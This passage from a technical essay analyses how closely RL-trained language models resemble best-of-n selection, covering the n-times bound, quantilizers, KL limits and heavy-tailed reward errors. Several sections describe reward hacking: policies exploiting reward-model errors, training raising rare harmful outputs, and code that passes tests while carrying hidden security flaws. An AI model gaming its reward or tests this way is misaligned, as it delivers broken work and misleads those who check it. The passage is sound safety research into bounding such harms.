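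The more recent paper *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* introduces QRPO, which trains a model using the percentiles of answers as rewards, with a KL penalty of weight β. The paper describes the ideal result as approximately best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, although matching the win rate gives about 1/β − 1. Most of the best models in its experiments used β = 0.003, for which both formulas give an N of about 330.

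The paper reports AlpacaEval win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after QRPO training on two datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. It also gives win rates adjusted for answer length, because the automatic judge tends to favour longer answers.

| Dataset and score | Before | After | Pass/fail count | Odds count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air, unadjusted | 10.8% | 56.5% | 7.3 | 10.7 |
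| Magpie-Air, length-adjusted | 18.1% | 50.6% | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| UltraFeedback, unadjusted | 10.8% | 65.6% | 9.3 | 15.8 |
| UltraFeedback, length-adjusted | 18.1% | 49.8% | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Adjusting for length reduces every count by at least half, and on UltraFeedback by nearly two-thirds or more, even though the answers being judged are the same. All the counts are also far below 330, possibly because training fell short of the ideal policy, because the judge ranks answers differently from the reward model used in training, or both. On Magpie-Air, the training percentiles also came from only one base-model answer per prompt.

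Sessa and colleagues made the most direct measurement of rank in this literature by tracking the mean log percentile of their summarization policies during training. A policy that perfectly imitated best-of-8 would have a mean of −0.125. Few other studies report this statistic, though it requires only base-model samples and the reward model already used in training.

### The same accuracy at different KL divergences

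Since 2025, several studies have compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, with no explicit KL penalty. Reinforcement learning matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model.

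On a pass/fail problem, equal success rates mean equal effective best-of-n counts, so the extra divergence from supervised fine-tuning reflected no additional selection for correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest possible KL divergence for a policy that always succeeds is log(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate. The minimizing policy samples from the base model until an answer is correct.

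They also constructed a small image-recognition task that makes the extra divergence easy to calculate. The model sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. Before fine-tuning, it learned to spread its answers evenly over the five acceptable digits. One version of supervised fine-tuning then taught it to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. For a model that was already always right, this change would add log 5, or 1.61 nats, of KL divergence without improving accuracy. The model would look like best-of-12 or best-of-13 if judged by KL divergence alone.

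The advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from training on the model's own answers. In the science task, a simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers also kept KL divergence low. A method that used wrong answers from another model as negative examples behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found lower KL divergence in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained with supervised fine-tuning, across several kinds of task.

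Together with the 2022 results, this suggests that, for a similar improvement, best-of-n tends to need the least KL divergence, reinforcement learning more, and supervised fine-tuning on outside examples the most. The studies use different tasks and models, so the sizes of the gaps can't be combined.

The divergence that doesn't improve rank may still matter, because KL divergence has been linked to forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, KL divergence on the new task predicted how much performance on older tasks declined. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in the digit experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52, and in some cases a larger KL divergence didn't mean more forgetting. Both studies mainly use the KL divergence from the base model to the trained one, so the usual formula for n doesn't apply to their figures.

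### A few changed words in a long answer

Long chains of reasoning make counts from KL divergence even less informative. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also built a hybrid that follows the base model except where the two models' most likely next tokens differ, when it uses the trained model's choice. The two differed at about 4% of positions.

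On 120 problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the base model solved 10.0% on one attempt, the hybrid 18.4% and the fully trained model 19.3%. The hybrid achieved about 90% of the fully trained model's improvement, with the base model choosing 96% of its tokens.

These figures give a minimum for the hybrid's KL divergence from the base model. Each borrowed token has a probability of at most one half under the base model, because another token is more likely, so borrowing it adds at least log 2, or 0.69 nats. The hybrid's answers average 6,217 tokens, of which about 249 are borrowed, so the total is at least 172 nats. An n calculated from KL divergence alone would be at least 10^75. But the base model solves 30% of the problems when given 16 attempts, so one attempt by the hybrid is worth fewer than 16 base-model attempts, and probably about three.

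Openings provide a smaller example of the same effect. The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin this way raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. One attempt with the forced opening is therefore worth about one and a half ordinary attempts. If the base model used this opening once in 1,000 answers, the KL divergence from forcing it would convert to an n of about 2,700. The opening does improve the answers, but by far less than its KL divergence suggests.

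*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measured the KL divergence per token between trained and base models on competition mathematics problems. It was largest at the start of the answer and then fell sharply. The divergence over the rest of the answer still adds up, since a 6,500-token answer at 0.01 nats per token accumulates 65 nats.

Counts calculated from success rates also vary, but much less. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained solved 84.4% on one attempt, while its base model solved 82.9% with 16. One trained attempt was worth more than 16 base-model attempts, compared with 2.3 for the Qwen2.5-Math model that Chen and colleagues tested on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' base model, the newer of the two, gained only about one percentage point between 8 and 16 attempts, so it kept failing the same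 problems. More sampling at the same settings would have helped little, and the high count partly reflects the lack of variety in the base model's attempts.

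## What the count says about rare and harmful outputs

A modest effective best-of-n count does not guarantee safety. A policy that really is best-of-49 only chooses among 49 samples from its base model, so an output that was almost unheard of before training should still be very rare. This does not hold for every policy with an effective count of 49, which means only that its answers look like the best of 49 base-model samples.

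### The n-times bound

Best-of-n can return an answer only if at least one of its n draws produced it. If the base model gives the answer with probability p, the chance that at least one draw produces it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. Best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. The same holds for any set of answers, such as every wording of a dangerous instruction. The exact formula from Beirami and colleagues, F^n − F⁻^n, extends the bound to fractional counts above 1, because F and F⁻ differ by p and neither exceeds 1.

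The bound holds for any reward model. Even if the reward model ranks the most harmful answer first, best-of-49 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most about one in 20,000. Average harm also rises at most n-fold, provided that harm is never negative.

The guarantee weakens as n grows or as the base model gets worse. If the base model gives an answer once in a million tries, best-of-60,000 could return it 5.8% of the time. If the base model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, best-of-49 could return it 4.8% of the time.

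### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on *quantilizers* bases a safety proposal on a similar bound. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. This is threshold selection, and it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates this lemma. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, even if nobody can say in advance what the harms are.

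No policy with this guarantee has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. The guarantee must hold even if a single action causes all the harm, so no action's probability can exceed 1/q times its probability under the base model. Expected utility is then highest when the top-ranked actions each get that maximum, in order, until the probabilities add up to 1. With a cap of 64, for example, a quantilizer wins 99.2% of comparisons with the base model, while best-of-64 wins 98.5%.

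A count calculated from the win rate sets a lower limit on the largest increase in an answer's likelihood, but no upper limit. To win n/(n + 1) of comparisons with base-model samples, a policy must make some answers at least (n + 1)/2 times as likely as they were under the base model. A count of 49, for example, means that some answers became at least 25 times as likely.

The quantilizer's guarantee also doesn't cover every case. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If hidden benefits normally offset hidden costs, selection might keep the costs and lose the benefits. Carey proves that when hidden rewards can be arbitrarily good or bad, there is no guarantee for any policy except one that simply imitates the base distribution.

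MIRI also mentions repeated games as a weakness, partly because the bound compounds. Suppose a model writes an answer in ten blocks and takes the best of four candidates for each block. If a harmful answer needs a particular continuation in every block, each with probability one quarter, the base model writes it about once in a million tries. With blockwise selection, the model could write it 2.2% of the time, or about 23,000 times as often. Ordinary best-of-4 could make it at most four times as likely.

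Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They did better on the real aim than reinforcement learning in all three tasks, because reinforcement learning exploited the proxy. But only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the hopping task clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations. In the pinball task, the only one where the theory gives a useful guarantee, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

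A network trained this way only approximates a quantilizer, so the 1/q bound doesn't strictly apply to it. Models trained to imitate best-of-n have the same problem.

### How a trained policy can break the bound

Suppose a policy behaves like best-of-49 on 99% of its attempts and gives one particular harmful answer on the other 1%. The base model gives that answer once in a million tries, and it ranks at the 98th percentile. The policy's win rate is still 98% and its count is still 49, but the harmful answer is 10,000 times as likely as it was under the base model. The KL divergence rises only from 2.91 to 2.97 nats, and the remainder, the part that rank doesn't account for, is 0.05 nats.

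Even perfect training can break the bound. With normally distributed rewards and a 90% win rate, the ideal policy under a KL penalty shifts rewards up by 1.81 standard deviations. Answers that score at least five standard deviations above the old mean then go from one in 3.5 million to one in 1,400. Best-of-9 has the same win rate but would make those answers at most nine times as likely, or about one in 390,000.

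A limit on KL divergence gives some protection, but much less than the n-times bound. If an event has probability p under the base model and s under the policy, the KL divergence is at least

s·log(s/p) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

A policy reaches this minimum if it changes only how often the event happens. With p at one in a million and a KL divergence of 10 nats, s can be as high as 76%. Best-of-60,000 has the same KL divergence but can't raise the event's probability above 6%. If the event's answers outrank all others, a policy that gives them 76% of the time has a win rate of 88%. That converts to an effective best-of-n count of only about 7.5.

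The gap widens for rarer events. If the base probability is one in a trillion, best-of-60,000 can raise it to at most 6 in 100 million, while a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model can raise it to as much as 39%.

An intermediate measure is the average ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's, taken over the policy's own answers. For best-of-n it is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. This average equals one plus the *chi-squared divergence*, and it gives very large ratios far more weight than KL divergence does. The table shows how often a policy could give a one-in-a-million answer if its only constraint were matching best-of-n on one measure.

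| Measure that matches best-of-n | n = 64 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 0.0064% | 6% |
| Average probability ratio | 0.56% | 17% |
| KL divergence | 27% | 76% |
| Win rate | 100% | 100% |

The last row has no limit below 100% because the answer could sit at exactly the percentile that gives the right win rate.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the average ratio to limit the damage from a reward model's errors. The reward model's average absolute error on a policy's answers is at most its root-mean-square error on base-model answers times the square root of the average ratio. That square root is 5.7 for best-of-64 and 173 for best-of-60,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) presents a more cautious selection method, related to training with a chi-squared penalty. It weights answers in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a cutoff,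 instead of exponentially.

### Behaviour that the ranking misses

Suppose the reward for a programming task depends only on whether the program passes its tests. If 1% of the base model's programs contain a security flaw that doesn't affect the test results, best-of-n leaves the rate at 1%. Training could raise it to 100% without changing any percentile. This would add log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the remainder, where it would look much like a harmless change of style. Percentiles also don't reflect the size of a reward, so an answer that exploits an enormous scoring error can rank just above an ordinary good one.

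Sampling the base model is rarely enough to determine how common a harmful output was before training. A one-in-a-million output has a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 answers. It takes about three million answers without a particular harmful output to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in a million. Even then, the result applies only to the prompts sampled.

On unfamiliar prompts, the base model may be more likely to misbehave than expected. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a base model that predicts the actions of trusted people. In a new situation, a good predictor has to assign some probability to actions those people would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely.

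Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor and any kind of event that has not happened before. After such an event, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the predictor in KL divergence, however safe the people it predicts are. This is possible because the predictor must give some weight to the hypothesis that people behave normally until the event and then maximize reward. If a program needs 20 extra bits to describe this switch, the hypothesis gets at least about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. A policy that acts on it therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, over the agent's whole lifetime. A limit that allows this much divergence does not rule out the behaviour. True best-of-49 over whole lifetimes would still keep the behaviour rare if the predictor gave it at most a one-in-a-million chance.

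Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with the pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B as the base. Mixtral too rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and reinforcement learning exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and examines when a KL penalty protects the utility. This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

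"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose a base-model answer's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to the mean reward, at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, but at only 0.00015 nats. The best-of-n counts for these two policies, calculated from their win rates, are 1.02 and 1.00002. If the extreme rewards are errors, the increase in mean reward is worthless, though almost every answer is as good as before.

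The problem extends beyond KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also analyse keeping only answers above a reward threshold. If the errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, the average utility of the selected answers falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises. Nearly all the answers that pass a very high threshold then do so because of an extreme error.

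When errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, a KL penalty does help. The paper's theorem is that utility then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided utility itself has no upper limit. The printed proof is circular, but a direct argument works if the tails are light enough for the ideal policy to exist at every penalty weight. That policy multiplies each base-model probability by an exponential function of utility plus error, which splits into one factor for utility and one for error. Because utility and error are independent, the policy selects on utility just as it would with a perfect reward at the same penalty weight. But it also selects on error, which uses up some of the KL budget. If both are normal and the error has three times the variance of the utility, 10 nats raise mean utility by 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 under a perfect reward.

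Independence is essential here. In one of their counterexamples, large errors occur only on answers of middling utility. Selecting ever more strictly on the proxy then picks out those middling answers. (The paper gives the limit of their average utility as 0. It should be 1, the top of the middling range, but either way it stops growing.)

To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, and the rewards looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one they found for 1% of answers would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03, and the sequence is so improbable that the KL divergence would be 13 nats. This is good evidence against the kind of exploit their theorem describes, which gains a lot of reward for little KL divergence.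 However, 16,000 samples are too few to show much about one-in-a-million answers, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

The true objective fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, and light tails don't explain why. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility were not independent in those experiments. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

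Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" to mean that many answers score close to the reward's upper limit. Because their rewards have such a limit, all of them are light-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' definition. The Best-of-Tails method estimates how heavily answers cluster near the limit for each prompt and selects more cautiously where they cluster more. This improved results over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

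### Does RLHF resemble best-of-n?

In a debate among alignment researchers in the comments on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), davidad argued that training is more dangerous than filtering a model's samples. People tend to approve of answers that look well reasoned, and in ordinary text, such answers also tend to be coherent. Filtering keeps that correlation, but reinforcement learning can break it by teaching the model to look well reasoned without being coherent.

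Buck replied that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only reweights the base model's answers by an exponential function of the reward. It therefore has no general tendency to cause more of this damage than best-of-n. Which method does worse at a given reward depends on how the overseer's score and the true utility vary together.

Sam Marks offered a toy model in support of davidad's view. One component makes answers both true and persuasive, another makes them only true, and a third makes them only persuasive. Selecting the most persuasive samples also raises average truthfulness, because the first component contributes to both. Training adjusts the components' weights, and if the third is the most persuasive, it gets all the weight and truthfulness drops to zero. Paul Christiano pointed out that this model can't increase both qualities at once, and that with a KL penalty, only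 such a limit on capability could produce the mismatch between selection and training. Marks also doubted that the example explains the failures seen in practice, since best-of-n has failures of its own.

Erik Jenner gave a simpler case with two correlated normal quantities, X and Y. Picking the sample with the highest X out of 1,000 usually gives a high Y as well, but changing the model's parameters could raise X just as far without changing Y. With a correlation of 0.5, best-of-1,000 raises X by 3.2 standard deviations on average and Y by 1.6. The two shifts differ in KL divergence, which is 7.0 nats for raising X alone by 3.2 standard deviations and 5.25 nats for also raising Y by 1.6.

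LawrenceC mostly defended the KL penalty, but gave the best example against treating it as equivalent to filtering. In it, a model can write a million normal sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times. LawrenceC thought it very tricky, if not impossible, to find a penalty weight that works as well. It is impossible if all the sentences start out equally likely, because keeping the adversarial sentence below 1% requires a penalty weight of at least about 10,900, and at that weight the best normal sentence is less than 1% more likely than the worst.

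Replacing rewards with percentiles removes this difficulty because the adversarial sentence scores barely higher than the best normal one. At a 90% win rate, ideal training on percentiles makes any answer at most about ten times as likely, which is similar to the ninefold limit for best-of-9. Buck's comparison therefore works well for bounded rewards like percentiles, but badly for rewards with extreme outliers.

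LawrenceC also remarked that reinforcement learning often finds sentences with a cross-entropy of more than 30 nats under the base model, and that nobody will ever run best-of-e^30, which would take about ten trillion samples. The comparison requires KL divergence, which subtracts the policy's own entropy, because a long but ordinary answer also has high cross-entropy. LawrenceC added that best-of-e^30 would not clearly be safe either. Rohin Shah expected filtering to have worse problems than reinforcement learning at the extremes, because it can reach high scores only by finding more and more extreme outputs.

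### Measurements that would support the reassuring conclusion

The most direct way to check the n-times bound is to compare the probabilities that the policy and the base model give to the policy's answers. If any answer is more than n times as likely under the policy, the bound has failed. This will happen constantly for harmless reasons, such as a new stock opening phrase, so it is more useful to sort answers by behaviour and compare how often each model produces the harmful kind.

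The base model may produce harmful answers too rarely for their rate to be measured by sampling from it. If the policy produces them often enough, its answers can be used to estimate the base model's rate. Each harmful answer counts as the base model's probability of giving it divided by the policy's, and every other answer counts as 0. The average is an unbiased estimate of the base model's rate, as long as the policy can produce every harmful answer that the base model can. The estimate may be very noisy if the policy rarely gives the wordings that are most likely under the base model.

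A remainder would help only if it were extremely small. With a count of 49 and a remainder of half a nat, a policy could still give an answer about 8% of the time that the base model gives once in a million samples. Even to rule out a rate twice the limit for best-of-49 itself, the remainder would have to be below about 0.00002 nats, far less than anyone could measure.

Testing the trained model for the harmful behaviour takes less work and doesn't require a count. If about 61,000 answers included no harmful ones, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 49 in a million. That is the limit best-of-49 would guarantee for a behaviour that the base model produces once in a million answers. The test prompts must resemble those the model will get in use, and someone has to be able to recognise the harm.

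Developers who want a guaranteed bound can run best-of-n on the base model instead of training a policy to replace best-of-n. This requires generating n samples per answer, and the bound then depends only on n and on how often the base model produces harmful outputs on the prompts it receives.
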